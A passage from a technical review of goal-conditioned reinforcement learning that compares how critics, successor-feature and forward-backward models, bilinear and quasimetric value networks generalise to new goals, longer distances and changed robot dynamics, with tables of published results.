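DDPG's critic did badly even near the Kuka's training conditions, where an overfitted critic should have worked. Its error was 3.49 at a mass of 3, close to the training mass of 3.12, and 3.43 at the smallest spread of goals. The error was lower at masses of 4, 5 and 9 (2.14, 1.88 and 2.33). Bechtle and colleagues chose baseline seeds that had solved the task during training, to make the comparison fairer. DDPG's critic had therefore helped one policy succeed as the two learned together, but once frozen it could not train another policy to do nearly the same thing.

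The Kuka experiments show mainly that DDPG's critic could not train a policy from scratch. They can't show how performance declines away from the training goals, because performance was poor even on those goals. The reacher maps are therefore more informative about overfitting than the Kuka tables. *GEM* (2026), a paper on learning from recorded data, met a similar problem when it scaled the body masses of a simulated robot that has to reach goals in a maze. Every method's score fell to nearly zero, including that of plain imitation, so the paper does not interpret the result as a failure of the algorithm.

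Faccio and colleagues found on Swimmer that a frozen critic trained by regression can train fresh policies well. In the follow-up, *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, a randomly initialised policy could learn optimal behaviour from knowing how to act in three learned states on Swimmer and five on Hopper. The paper concludes that some popular benchmarks require only a few crucial state-action pairs, so these successes may not carry over to harder tasks. They still suggest that training on data from a wide range of policies matters, whereas DDPG's critic was trained only on data from the policies of a single run.

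The baselines also lacked the robot model that the meta-learned critic had in training. That is reasonable when comparing complete systems, but a fairer test of the training signal would use a value-fitting method that also differentiates through a model, as MAGE does.

DDPG was also trained without hindsight relabelling. Leaving it out kept the number of goals equal, since the meta-learned critic also had only four. But relabelling was by then a standard remedy for DDPG, and anyone who wanted a goal-conditioned critic to cover the whole workspace would probably have used it.

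The baselines also had a less obvious handicap in their inputs. As with the point mass, Bechtle and colleagues gave them only the difference s − g, not the state and the goal separately. This matters more for an arm, because its response to a torque depends on its pose. For example, an arm with two links of equal length and equal point masses at their ends is five times as hard to turn at the shoulder when it is straight as when it is folded back on itself. Two poses with different goals can have the same s − g, and DDPG's critic has to give them the same value even if one arm is straight and the other folded.

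Using only successful seeds partly offsets these disadvantages, because it removed baseline runs that had already failed in training. A better-equipped DDPG might still have done worse than the meta-learned critic, but the published gap can't be attributed to regression alone. The meta-learned critic's errors don't depend on the baselines, and the reacher maps are still good evidence that it could train new policies for new goals.

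Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments, although one inside a paper on a different subject would be easy to miss. The closest later evidence comes from other kinds of value function, which researchers have tested on a wider range of changes.

### Other value functions under changed dynamics

Successor features split Q into a prediction and a task:

Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w

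The vector ψ predicts the discounted future totals of certain features, such as visits to each room, and w gives the reward for each feature. A new task needs only a new w. But ψ also depends on how the world responds to actions, and *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) notes that earlier work on transfer mostly kept that fixed. Forward-backward (FB) representations use a similar split. A vector z describes the task and selects the policy, another vector F(s,a,z) describes where the agent will go under that policy, and Q is the dot product F · z.

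Accurate values are not essential after the dynamics change. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) added a vector describing the dynamics and tested the result on a three-by-four grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways. They trained on four combinations of slipperiness and penalty per step, then tested on 620 combinations covering the range between them, giving the agent the true settings each time. Averaged over five runs, the agent chose the best action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for a standard successor-feature method trained on the same data.

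Two restricted versions of their method are more relevant to critics. The first was trained with varied slipperiness but only one step cost, and the second with varied step costs but only one level of slipperiness. The first had a larger average error in Q (0.263 against 0.186) but chose the best action more often (91.3% against 86.8%). Nikulski and colleagues explain that an error in the values need not change which action scores highest. Choosing among four actions on a tiny grid is easier than finding the right torque, but the result supports the idea that a critic can be useful even when its estimates of returns are wrong.

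Larger changes to a robot's body did more damage. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, trained FB models on simulated robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping. They then tested the models at the usual values, which lie inside the training range, and at double those values, which lie outside it. The models were not told about the change. One version had a memory of the last 32 observations and actions, from which it could infer how the body was responding. Average scores over four movement tasks and five seeds were:

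| Robot | FB, usual values | FB with memory, usual values | FB, doubled | FB with memory, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 476 | 453 | 369 | 586 |
| Quadruped | 551 | 767 | 333 | 704 |
| Walker | 637 | 635 | 316 | 478 |

Without memory, the scores were between 22% and 50% lower at the doubled values. The heavier body explains only part of this drop on the walker, where an FB model with full information about the dynamics scored 637 at the usual values and 555 at double. On the Kuka, the meta-learned critic scored no worse when the mass at the end of the arm nearly tripled, even though it had trained with a single mass. But the tasks are very different. A running robot can fall if its timing is slightly off, while a slow arm can keep correcting until it reaches the pose.

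Changes to the layout of the world are harder still, because they can reverse which action is right. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, trained FB models on mazes whose doors and walls moved between episodes. If the open door is on the left in some mazes and on the right in others, a model that can't tell them apart averages the two futures and may steer the agent into the wall between them. The standard FB model did no better than random movement in two kinds of maze, even on layouts from its training set. New data alone would not help a frozen critic here, because its value estimates would still favour moving towards the wall however often the agent hit it.

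One remedy is to tell the model which environment it is in, but the method matters a great deal. The table compares three versions from Bobrin and colleagues. "Label" gives the model an ID number for each training environment. "Inferred" gives it a description of the dynamics that a second network infers from a short recording of random behaviour in the new environment.

| Test | FB, familiar / new | Label, familiar / new | Inferred, familiar / new |
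|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass in a maze | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 0.88 / 0.55 |
| Ant walking in wind | 390 / 250 | 780 / 50 | 740 / 640 |
| Scene with varied friction | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

The labels produced the best scores in familiar environments and the worst in new ones. A number assigned to one wind direction gives no information about another, so the model could only memorise what to do for each. The inferred descriptions place similar winds close together, so the model could interpolate between them. The friction test required extrapolation, since training values ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 and test values from 0.1 to 0.3, but Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow set of changes.

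A frozen value function may also contain better behaviour for the changed robot than the task vector z selects. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) trained FB models under one set of conditions, then altered the gravity, mass, friction or motor strength of three simulated robots. The standard procedure chooses the z whose policy best imitates a few expert recordings, and its returns fell most steeply as the changes grew. Agrawal and colleagues instead chose the z whose worst-case imitation error was smallest across a range of possible shifts in the states the robot would meet. This reduced the drop in returns in most settings without changing the trained model or using data from the altered robots.

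*BFM-Zero* (2025) reports the clearest test on hardware, using an FB model for a humanoid robot. During training, the researchers randomised the simulated physics and gave the networks a history of recent observations. Moving the model to a different simulator changed its performance by less than 7%. The researchers then fixed an extra 4 kilograms to the torso of a real Unitree G1 and had it stand on one leg. With the original z, the robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. After they searched for a better z without changing the networks, it kept its balance for more than 15 seconds.

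## Does the design of the value network decide how it generalises?

The design of a value network largely decides how it generalises, because the way the network combines its inputs shapes its output for goals that the training loss doesn't cover. In one set of experiments, a value function treated the far side of a wall as close to the goal, and changing the network but not the training method mostly corrected this error. However, no design has performed best on every task, and most of the evidence concerns new pairings of places seen in training, not goals in regions that training left out.

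### Splitting the dynamics from the goal

DDPG and most of its relatives join the state, action and goal into one list of numbers and feed it to a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a stack of ordinary fully connected layers. Suppose that training in some state has covered action a1 with goal g1 and action a2 with goal g2. As Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear Value Networks*, pointed out, this plain network may still be wrong about a1 with g2, although it has met both the action and the goal. They proposed a product instead:

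Q(s,a,g) = f(s,a) · φ(s,g)

Here f and φ are separate networks that each output 16 numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. f is meant to represent what happens next, and φ where to go. The effect of an action doesn't depend on the goal, so what f learns while the agent pursues one goal should help with others.

If f and φ each output one number, three known Q-values can determine a fourth. For example, if in some state Q is 2 for a1 with g1, 4 for a1 with g2, and 3 for a2 with g1, then changing the goal from g1 to g2 doubles φ, so Q for a2 with g2 must be 6. A plain network could output any value there. With 16 numbers, it takes more known values to determine the rest. The product also restricts the action gradient. Only f depends on the action, so the gradient is a weighted sum of 16 gradients learned from all the training goals together,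 and a new goal can change only the weights.

Schaul and colleagues had already used a product in 2015, but their φ, the "where to go" vector, depended only on the goal. Hong and colleagues argue that this is too restrictive around obstacles, because the vector is then the same wherever the agent is, even though an agent behind a wall has to start by moving away from the goal.

They tested new goals on a simulated Fetch robot arm in two ways. In one test, the training goals lay in the left half of the workspace and the new goals in the right half. In the other, the training goals lay near the centre and the new ones farther out. They switched hindsight relabelling off during the first stage, since it could have introduced the test goals early. Success rates at the end of that stage were:

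| Task | Plain, left | Bilinear, left | Plain, near | Bilinear, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 96% | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| Pick and place | 50% | 59% | 91% | 96% |
| Slide | 81% | 48% | 96% | 90% |

They then continued training the critic and the policy on the new goals, with relabelling. The bilinear network did better than the plain one on every task in both tests, including sliding, where it had started out weaker. When they froze f and retrained only φ, the critic still beat the plain network but levelled off well below the full version, so f had not captured the dynamics completely. These tests measured how quickly a critic adapts to new goals when it gets new data. Bechtle and colleagues' test was harder because their critics stayed frozen.

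On a simulated Shadow hand, which turns blocks, eggs and pens in its fingers, Hong and colleagues measured only learning speed. The bilinear network learned faster on six of eight tasks and equally fast on the other two. On the Fetch arm, it learned faster on about half of the eight tasks. Two other ways of splitting the inputs, f(s,a)·φ(a,g) and f(s,a,g)·φ(g), did worse. A version that replaced the dot product with the negative distance −‖f(s,a) − φ(s,g)‖ started a little more slowly but ended up equally good.

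### Why the cost of reaching a goal is a kind of distance

If the agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, and there is no discounting, the best possible value is minus the smallest number of steps, d(s,g). This number obeys the triangle inequality:

d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z)

One way to get from x to z is through y, so the shortest route from x to z can't be longer than the shortest route through y. Unlike an ordinary distance, d can differ between the two directions. For example, dropping off a ledge is easier than climbing back up. A distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may be asymmetric is called a quasimetric. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) identifies forced symmetry as a limitation of earlier learned distances.

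Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that the triangle inequality still holds when steps are discounted. With γ = 0.9, trips of 3, 4 and 7 steps have discounted lengths of 2.71, 3.44 and 5.22, and 5.22 is less than 2.71 + 3.44 = 6.15. If a network always obeys the inequality, its values for some pairs of places limit its values for others. For example, without discounting, if it estimates 3 steps from x to y and 4 from y to z, it can't estimate more than 7 from x to z, even if it never trained on that pair.

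Liu and colleagues' metric residual network (MRN) guarantees the inequality by adding two parts:

d(x,y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ + max over i of max(0, h_i(x) − h_i(y))

The first part is the straight-line distance between encoded points. The second adds distance in one direction only. Suppose the encodings of the top and bottom of a ledge are 2 apart, and a single h is 5 at the bottom and 0 at the top. The total distance is then 2 + 5 = 7 for climbing and 2 for dropping.

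Wang and Isola (2022) noticed in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* that the original formula squared the straight-line part, so it can violate the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. They removed the square and proposed a new design, the interval quasimetric embedding (IQE).

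IQE encodes each place as several rows of numbers. For one row, the distance from u to v is the total length covered by the intervals from u_j to v_j, counting overlaps once and ignoring any interval in which v_j is below u_j. If u is (0, 1) and v is (2, 3), the intervals run from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, so the distance from u to v is 3 and the distance from v to u is 0. The triangle inequality holds because any point between u_j and w_j lies either between u_j and v_j or between v_j and w_j, so a detour through v covers at least as much of the line as going directly from u to w. The network then adds up the row distances or mixes their average with their maximum.

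Wang and Isola tested generalisation directly on a map of 685,230 web pages. They trained networks to predict how many links separate one page from another, then measured the errors on 150,000 pairs outside the training set:

| Network | Squared error in discounted distance (× 0.001) | Average error in links, reachable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| IQE, rows added | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| Plain | 3.09 | 2.12 |
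| Plain, with a penalty for breaking the inequality | 2.81 | 2.21 |
| MRN, corrected | 6.88 | 2.51 |
| MRN, original | 10.82 | 2.88 |
| Symmetric distance | 17.60 | 7.54 |

Building the inequality into the network worked much better than penalising violations. But the corrected MRN, which also obeys the inequality exactly, did worse than a plain network, so obeying the inequality isn't enough to ensure accuracy.

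Quasimetric networks also helped with Q-learning on recorded data. In a grid-world with one-way doors, they generally reached more goals than plain networks or simple dot products and needed fewer recorded trajectories. Liu and colleagues put an MRN critic into DDPG with hindsight relabelling and tested it on 12 Fetch and Shadow hand tasks. Over five seeds, it matched or beat every alternative, including the plain and bilinear networks, on all 12 tasks. The test goals were drawn at random from each task's usual range, so these results are evidence about learning speed, not about goals in a new region.

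### Values that leak through walls

A maze has two corridors, in rows 0 and 2, separated by a wall that fills row 1 except for a gap at column 9. Cell A is at (0, 0) and the goal, cell B, is at (0, 2), directly across the wall. The shortest route from A to B goes nine steps right, two up and nine left, for a total of 20 steps, so the correct value of A is −20.

A plain network receives only the coordinates and tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. If its values followed the straight-line distance to B, A would have a value of −2. An agent at (3, 0) should go right, towards the gap, but each step left would seem to bring it closer to the goal. It would walk to A and get stuck against the wall there. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call this error overgeneralisation.

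A quasimetric network's distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, which limits this error. Suppose the network has correctly learned that (1, 0) is 1 step from A and 19 steps from B. Then 19 ≤ 1 + d(A,B), so d(A,B) must be at least 18. With B as the goal, the network can't return −2 for A and the correct −19 for (1, 0), as a plain network can, but it can still be wrong about both cells at once.

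Kang and colleagues studied this problem on OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed recordings, without any further practice. Its tasks include steering a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid through mazes, and using a robot arm to move cubes or operate drawers, windows and locks. They began with two existing methods:

- GCIVL uses TD learning, usually with a plain network. Its loss penalises values that are too low more than values that are too high, which pushes the estimates towards the best outcomes in the data.
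- QRL uses a quasimetric network, usually IQE, and no TD learning. As *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) explains, it makes the distances between states and goals as large as possible while holding every recorded step to its actual cost.

In plots of an ant maze, GCIVL's high values leaked through the walls and QRL's didn't. Kang and colleagues then swapped the networks to find out whether the objective or the architecture was responsible:

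| Training method | With a plain network | With IQE |
|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | Values leak through walls | Much less leakage |
| QRL | Training fails | Values follow the corridors |

They concluded that QRL's advantage comes from its architecture. The GCIVL row supports this, because only the network changed. The QRL row is weaker evidence. QRL pushes distances up, and the triangle inequality stops them from growing without limit by capping each distance at the length of any recorded path between the two states. A plain network has no such cap, so QRL would probably fail with one whatever the cause of the leaks.

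Kang and colleagues also found leakage in two TD methods other than GCIVL, both with plain networks. They found it too in a contrastive method, which learns to recognise states that occur later on the same trajectory, when it used a dot product to compare states and goals.

Learning good values in mazes did not guarantee good results on other tasks. On manipulation tasks, QRL's success rate was 5% with one cube, 1% with two and 5% on the scene with drawers and locks. GCIVL with a plain network scored 53%, 36% and 42% on the same tasks. GCIVL with IQE did not fall as low as QRL, but it tended to do worse than the plain version on manipulation and didn't match QRL in the mazes. The training objective therefore matters as well as the architecture.

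### A distance with two encoders

Kang and colleagues' own design, the latent alignment network (LAN), is

V(s,g) = −‖φ(s) − ψ(g)‖

where φ encodes the state and ψ, a different network, encodes the goal. The formula is close to the distance version that Hong and colleagues had tried, without the action and with a goal encoder that ignores the state. Because the encoders differ, a state need not be at distance zero from itself, and LAN is not strictly a quasimetric.

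It does obey a looser rule, although the paper doesn't derive it. Writing d(s,g) for ‖φ(s) − ψ(g)‖, ordinary geometry gives

d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,y) + d(y,z)

so the protection against leaks remains as long as d(y,y) is small. Training encourages this, because in a fifth of the examples for the value function the goal is the current state. The same geometry also limits how asymmetric LAN can be, since d(x,y) and d(y,x) can differ by at most d(x,x) + d(y,y). For the ledge that costs 7 to climb and 2 to descend, these two self-distances would have to add up to at least 5. LAN should therefore suit a maze that the agent can cross in both directions better than a world with one-way doors.

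The complete algorithm, latent-aligned value learning (LAVL), combines LAN with two other components. One is a penalty on sharp jumps in value between neighbouring states. The other is a hierarchical policy from an earlier method, HIQL, in which a high-level policy proposes a subgoal 10 to 100 steps ahead and a low-level policy tries to reach it. HIQL itself uses a plain value network. Average success rates over eight seeds were:

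| Method | Medium mazes | Large mazes | Giant mazes | One cube | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 48% | 16% | 0% | 53% | 42% |
| QRL | 58% | 45% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| HIQL | 87% | 51% | 21% | 15% | 38% |
| OTA | 89% | 78% | 68% | 9% | 30% |
| LAVL | 94% | 85% | 85% | 83% | 88% |

LAVL had the best score, or tied for it, on 20 of 22 datasets. On the other two, both humanoid mazes, LAVL scored 74% and 83%, while OTA, a descendant of HIQL with a separate value function for long-range planning, scored 83% and 92%.

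The count depends on which scores are used for CGCIVL, another competing method. Its published results used hand-picked features, such as the robot's position, for some tasks and a single-level policy for others. Kang and colleagues reran it with learned subgoals and a hierarchical policy on every task, which makes the comparison more uniform but lowers CGCIVL's scores. With the published scores, LAVL would lead or tie on 17 datasets, and CGCIVL would lead by 98% to 87% in one point maze and by small margins on two cube tasks.

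LAN accounts for only part of LAVL's success. Kang and colleagues tested it with and without the hierarchical policy, using three seeds for the new runs:

| Task | Plain network, one policy | LAN, one policy | Plain network, hierarchy | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 16% | 52% | 91% | 92% |
| Ant, giant maze | 0% | 1% | 65% | 83% |
| One cube | 53% | 68% | 15% | 79% |
| Scene | 42% | 64% | 38% | 87% |

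In the giant maze, LAN was almost useless without the hierarchy. On the manipulation tasks, the hierarchy lowered success with a plain network but raised it with LAN. A better value network helped in every comparison but did not solve the longest tasks by itself.

### Does a strict quasimetric help or hinder TD learning?

Kang and colleagues argue that the strict structure can hinder learning. The optimal value function is a quasimetric, but the intermediate estimates in TD learning need not be, and neither does the function that minimises the TD loss. In the maze, an early error could put A only 2 steps from B. The triangle inequality would then force every cell that is k steps from A to be within k + 2 steps of B. This would lower the estimated distance to B along much of the corridor, whereas a plain network could keep the error local. The same mechanism also spreads correct values, which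 is the argument for quasimetrics.

Replacing LAN with other designs inside LAVL gave mixed results. The table shows each design's best average success rate across three strengths of the penalty on jumps, with three seeds. "Shared encoder" means the symmetric distance ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖.

| Task | LAN | IQE | MRN | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze | 91% | 45% | 29% | 46% |
| Ant, giant maze | 78% | 78% | 73% | 77% |
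| Humanoid, giant maze | 80% | 80% | 75% | 83% |
| One cube | 79% | 34% | 35% | 40% |
| Scene | 87% | 26% | 31% | 14% |

The strict designs kept up in the ant and humanoid mazes but fell far behind on manipulation. Compression could also explain the manipulation results. LAVL compresses each subgoal into a code of 10 numbers. With LAN, only the goal passes through this code, and the state encoder receives the full state. The other three designs encode states and goals the same way, so they also compress the state to 10 numbers and may lose details that matter for handling objects.

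A comparison without the hierarchy avoids this problem. Kang and colleagues trained three networks with GCXVL, another TD method, at three settings of its temperature parameter. With one cube, the best scores were 54% for LAN, 47% for a plain network and 28% for IQE. With two cubes, they were 51%, 37% and 40%. IQE therefore did worse than the plain network on only one of the two tasks, and LAN's lead over IQE was smaller than in the hierarchical test. LAN was also sensitive to the temperature. At the lowest setting it scored 5% and 1%, worse than both other networks.

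This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that MRN improved TD learning on manipulation tasks. But their critic doesn't guarantee the triangle inequality between states, although its formula suggests it does. One encoder takes the state and action, and another takes the state and goal, so the encoding of a goal changes as the agent moves, and the inequality is guaranteed only between the encoded points. Kang and colleagues' version of MRN guarantees it between states because it uses one encoder for states and goals. The two sets of results are compatible if a loose distance structure helps TD learning on manipulation and a strict one can hurt. Liu and colleagues' agents also gathered their own data, which gave them a chance to correct optimistic mistakes.

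Researchers still use strict designs. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses MRN for both Q and V. *NFTR* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to help decide how strongly a policy should imitate each recorded action, and doesn't require the distances to be accurate.

### Better codes for goals, or for states?

One can also change the value network's inputs instead of its design. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by its distances from all other states. If the maze above had three landmarks (A, the gap in the wall, and B), A would be represented as (0, 10, 20) and B as (20, 10, 0). These representations are very different, even though A and B have almost the same coordinates. The paper proves that the full set of distances contains enough information for the best possible policy, and that, under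 certain assumptions, irrelevant noise in the observations does not affect it.

In practice the distances are unknown, so the method first trains a value function of the form ψ(s)·φ(g). It then discards ψ and gives φ(g) to a separate learning algorithm as the description of the goal. On 13 OGBench tasks with GCIVL, using φ(g) instead of the raw goal raised average success from 34% to 41%. φ(g) was also more robust to random noise added to the test goals, which is a mild test of unfamiliar goals.

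The dot product gave better goal codes than a symmetric distance (42% against 38%), which Park and colleagues attribute to its greater flexibility. Training the policy directly from the structured value function, without a second, less constrained one, did worse on five of six tasks but much better in the large ant maze (58% against 28%). Structure also helped most in mazes in the quasimetric experiments.

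Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, doubt that the distances in the goal code matter. They tested GCIVL in the large ant maze with three kinds of code. It succeeded 32.2% of the time with Park and colleagues' learned code, 30.0% with exact shortest-path distances, and 31.9% with random numbers assigned to each cell. A code that identified the goal was enough, even if it contained no distances.

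Success rose by 39.6 percentage points when the researchers attached the same random numbers to the agent's cell instead of the goal's. They then replaced the random numbers in the network's input with sines and cosines of the agent's position, which don't require a map. This raised success from 32.2% to 83.9% with the learned goal code and from 15.7% to 71.0% with raw goals. Such features make nearby positions easier to tell apart, which might reduce leakage through walls, but Sakib and colleagues say the exact mechanism is unknown. The method did not help with manipulation or in the point mazes, where the position already makes up much of the input.

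The random goal codes contain no information about which cells are close together, so a network couldn't generalise to the code of a cell that was never a training goal. The success of networks using these codes implies that the relabelled training data already covered the cells containing the test goals. High scores in these mazes therefore show that a network can connect familiar places over long distances. The left-to-right and near-to-far tests of Hong and colleagues did move the goals to a new region, but the critic received further training before it was evaluated.

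## Can training on nearby goals be enough for distant ones?

In theory, an agent can reach distant goals after training only on nearby ones, as long as it has learned to reach every nearby goal from any starting point. It must also act, when given a distant goal, as it would if given the next waypoint on the way there. Trained agents meet these conditions only in part, so they succeed less often as goals get farther away. Recent experiments show that also training on distant goals, the obvious remedy, can make a policy worse at nearby ones.

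### From short trips to long ones

In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach call a policy planning-invariant if it takes the same action for a distant goal g as for a waypoint w that a planner has picked on the way there:

π(a|s,g) = π(a|s,w)

In the two-corridor maze described earlier, an agent at A should step right whether its goal is the gap in the wall or cell B on the other side. A policy that steps right for the gap but pushes against the wall for B is not planning-invariant.

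A policy has horizon generalisation if being optimal for all starts and goals less than some distance c apart makes it optimal for all starts and goals, however far apart. Myers and colleagues prove that planning invariance leads to this property. For a deterministic world, they first assume that the policy is optimal for every pair less than c apart, then consider a goal g that is less than 2c from the state s.

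1. Some state w on a shortest route from s to g is less than c from s and less than c from g.
2. The policy is optimal for w, so its action for w begins a shortest route to w.
3. Since w is on a shortest route to g, the same action also begins a shortest route to g.
4. By planning invariance, the policy takes this action when its goal is g.

The agent is now one step closer, and the same argument applies until it reaches the goal. The policy is therefore optimal for every pair less than 2c apart. Repeating the argument from 2c extends this distance to 4c, then 8c, and so on. If c is 10 steps, seven doublings cover 1,280 steps. Without planning invariance, the argument fails at its fourth step. The paper constructs a policy without this property that is optimal for goals up to H steps away but picks a wrong action for a goal H + 1 steps away.

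The starting assumption is demanding because the policy must solve nearby goals from every state. If the agent hadn't learned to pass through one doorway, every route through it would fail. A random policy shows why the assumption is needed. It is perfectly planning-invariant because it ignores the goal, but it is bad at short trips and worse at long ones. The theorem also covers only new pairings of places the agent has already seen, so it can't explain the results of Bechtle and colleagues, whose four training goals left most of the arm's workspace uncovered.

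Myers and colleagues recommend obtaining planning invariance in practice with quasimetric networks, whose structure guarantees the triangle inequality. They prove that an agent can be planning-invariant if it always takes the action that leaves the smallest distance to the goal, but they define that agent using the exact distance. A learned distance can obey the triangle inequality and be correct for every short trip, yet be useless for long ones. For example, suppose a network assigns a distance of 1 to every pair of different positions among the five in a row. This obeys the inequality and is correct for neighbours. An agent at 2 with its goal at 3 will step right, because that brings the distance to 0. If its goal is at 5, both of its neighbours appear to be 1 step from the goal, so it has no reason to prefer either. The training loss therefore has to push distant states apart as well,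 as QRL does by making distances as large as the recorded steps allow.

### How quickly success fades

Since no trained policy is perfect, each doubling of the distance loses something. Myers and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the success rate is multiplied by a constant η at each doubling. If the agent always succeeds within its training distance, its success rates farther out are:

| Distance, as a multiple of the training distance | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
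|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| η = 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| η = 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% |

They add up the success rate over all distances and call the total the reach. The training range contributes 1. In the worst case, the agent succeeds at rate η between 1 and 2 times the training distance, at η² between 2 and 4 times, and so on:

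reach = 1 + η · 1 + η² · 2 + η³ · 4 + … = 1 + η / (1 − 2η), if η < 1/2

With η = 0.1 the reach is 1.125, hardly better than no generalisation. With η = 0.4 it is 3. With η = 1/2 it is infinite, because each doubling of distance halves the success rate but covers twice as wide a range, and so adds another 0.5 to the total.

An agent with infinite reach can still fail at most distant goals. At η = 0.5, it fails 97% of the time at 32 times its training distance. The critical value only separates finite from infinite total reach, and this distinction matters less in real mazes because they are finite.

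The first experiment used a small maze and stored distances in a table instead of a neural network. A random policy made 3,000 trips of 50 steps, and only 14% of possible start-goal pairs appeared together on any trip. Myers and colleagues estimated distances from these trips, then repeatedly replaced each d(s,g) with the smallest value of d(s,w) + d(w,g) over all waypoints w. Once the table stopped changing, an agent that followed it generalised almost perfectly to long trips. The procedure closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths, so the experiment demonstrates the principle more than it tests learning.

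They then trained small networks on the maze with contrastive reinforcement learning, which encodes a state and action as one vector and a possible goal as another. Training brings the vectors together if the goal came later on the same trajectory and pushes them apart if it came from a different one. CMD-1, which uses a quasimetric network, had an η of about 0.8. Networks that used the straight-line distance between the two vectors had an η of about 0.5, and an ordinary MLP did worse. The straight-line distance may have done fairly well because it has the same form as the LAN network of Kang and colleagues, which satisfies a looser version of the triangle inequality. Apart from the random policy, the methods that generalised best over distance also gained least from an explicit planner, as the theory predicts.

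A harder test used a simulated four-legged ant, trained on starts and goals at most 10 metres apart. How well the methods generalised to longer distances depended on both the loss and the network, and none generalised perfectly. CMD-1 also had a higher η than a standard contrastive network in a winding ant maze and with a humanoid robot, in tests of up to 50 metres.

Only the values of η for longer distances measure generalisation beyond the training range, because 5 and 10 metres both lie within it. The ratio can also be high when both success rates are low. For example, an agent that succeeds 4% of the time at 25 metres and 3% at 50 has an η of 0.75.

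Generalising over distance may also help TD learning, which should in principle extend values to distant goals on its own. In an S-shaped maze with recordings only 10 steps long, Myers and colleagues compared two contrastive networks on goals more than 100 steps away. The network that reached more of these goals also came closer to satisfying the Bellman equation, although neither network was trained to satisfy it.

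*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* extends this idea with a method called MQE. Its target for the distance to a goal is the cost of the next K recorded steps plus the estimated distance from the state they lead to, with K chosen at random. After training on pieces of ant-maze recordings only 4 metres long, MQE was the only one of the four methods compared to succeed at all in the largest, "colossal" mazes. The other three included the hierarchical method HIQL. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) cautions that MQE relies on stronger assumptions about the structure of the values than ordinary TD methods do, and that it can be sensitive to errors in those assumptions.

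### Joining pieces of different recordings

An agent that has seen only short trips has to stitch them together to reach a distant goal. An example with three places in a row, A, B and C, shows why this is hard for imitation. Suppose one recording goes from A to B, another from B to C, and in a third the agent waits at A for a step. The agent has to get from A to C.

At A, the recordings train goal-conditioned imitation to go right when the goal is B and to wait when the goal is A. They include no examples from A with C as the goal, so a policy that goes right when the goal is C fits the data perfectly, but so does one that waits forever. Which policy a network learns may depend on something as arbitrary as whether its encoding of C is closer to its encoding of B or of A.

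As on the line of five positions, TD learning avoids the problem by replaying the first recording with C as the goal. With γ = 0.9, going right from A is worth 0.81 and waiting first is worth only 0.729, so the agent goes right. This is dynamic programming, which builds the value of a long route from the values of shorter ones. Ghugare and colleagues point out that dynamic programming doesn't require Q-learning's search for the best action. SARSA, a TD method that evaluates the policy behind the data, can also connect places that never appeared on the same trajectory.

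Researchers have tried to give imitation the same ability. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy an extra input, an estimate of how likely an action is to lead to the goal. A generative network learns these estimates from the recordings, and the policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state, the goal and the estimate. At test time, the policy receives the highest estimate that the data support, so it should pick the action with the best chance of success.

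The paper's example raises a doubt about how this produces stitching. One recording runs from s0 through s2 to s3, and the other from s1 through s2 to g. The paper gives the probability of reaching g from s0 by way of s2 as 1/2, because half the recordings that pass through s2 continue to g. But this calculation already chains the two recordings. Since g never follows s0 in either recording, a table of what followed s0 would give g a probability of zero. The method has no bootstrapping to connect the recordings, so it must depend on the generative network generalising correctly from one to the other.

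Training on nearby goals seems to work for distant ones often enough to be useful. The method improved imitation in every point-maze and ant-maze stitching test, and it beat earlier methods that add goals from other trajectories to the training data. A version that aims for high returns instead of a specific goal scored 316.4 in total over six ant-maze datasets, compared with 126.3 for Decision Transformer, a standard imitation method. Two TD methods, CQL and IQL, scored 371.2 and 432.0. This version therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap between Decision Transformer and IQL.

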